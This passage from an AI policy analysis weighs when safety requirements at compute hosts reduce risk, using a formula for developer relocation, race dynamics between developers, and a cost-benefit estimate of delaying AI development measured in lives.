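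A strict host could also increase risk if its rules persuade a developer to train somewhere less careful. Suppose a requirement lowers risk by r if the developer stays, but risk rises by k if it leaves. If q is the probability that it leaves, the requirement reduces risk on average only when

q < r / (r + k).

If a developer's leaving would do as much harm as a safety requirement does good, the requirement helps as long as the developer is more likely to stay than leave. If leaving would do three times as much harm, the requirement helps only if the chance of leaving is below 25%. A host with no serious rivals can be confident that the chance is that low, but one competing with several similar sites may not be.

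This objection is strongest for physical security and inspection. Moving training from a well-guarded site to one where thieves could copy the weights might do more harm than the first host's rule could prevent. For model testing, k is usually smaller, because the existing state and EU laws mostly apply to a developer or its sales wherever it trains its models.

In a model by Jensen and colleagues, when one developer is much more concerned about safety than its rival, making computing cheaper for the careful developer usually improves safety more than helping the rival does. By the same reasoning, a cost that falls only on the careful developer could make the race more dangerous. But when a developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival, subsidizing it often makes the outcome less safe, so it is hard to know which real companies a government should help.

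### When delay is a benefit

People who want slower AI development would count some delay as a gain, since it gives researchers time to study models and governments time to prepare. The California ballot measure reflects this view, since its commission could postpone increases in AI capability. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also don't want the overall AI buildout to accelerate. They want democracies to gain ground on their rivals, which could still happen if construction slowed everywhere.

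A delay at one site may bring little benefit, because the developer can train the same model elsewhere. Delaying the whole field would bring larger benefits and larger losses. Jones notes in his 2025 paper that if AI reduces mortality, people may be right to accept relatively large risks to get it. He also cites work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggesting that faster growth could be safer if it shortens a dangerous period.

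Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent 10% of the roughly 3 million deaths in the United States each year. If delaying the whole field by a month postponed that benefit by a month, about 25,000 more people would die. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $250 billion, though the same method would put a lower value on the remaining years of people who were already old. To offset those deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk of AI killing all Americans by about 1 in 14,000, which is less than a hundredth of the total risk if that risk is 1%. The delay might achieve this if it were spent on useful safety research, but not if it were spent waiting for a form to be approved.
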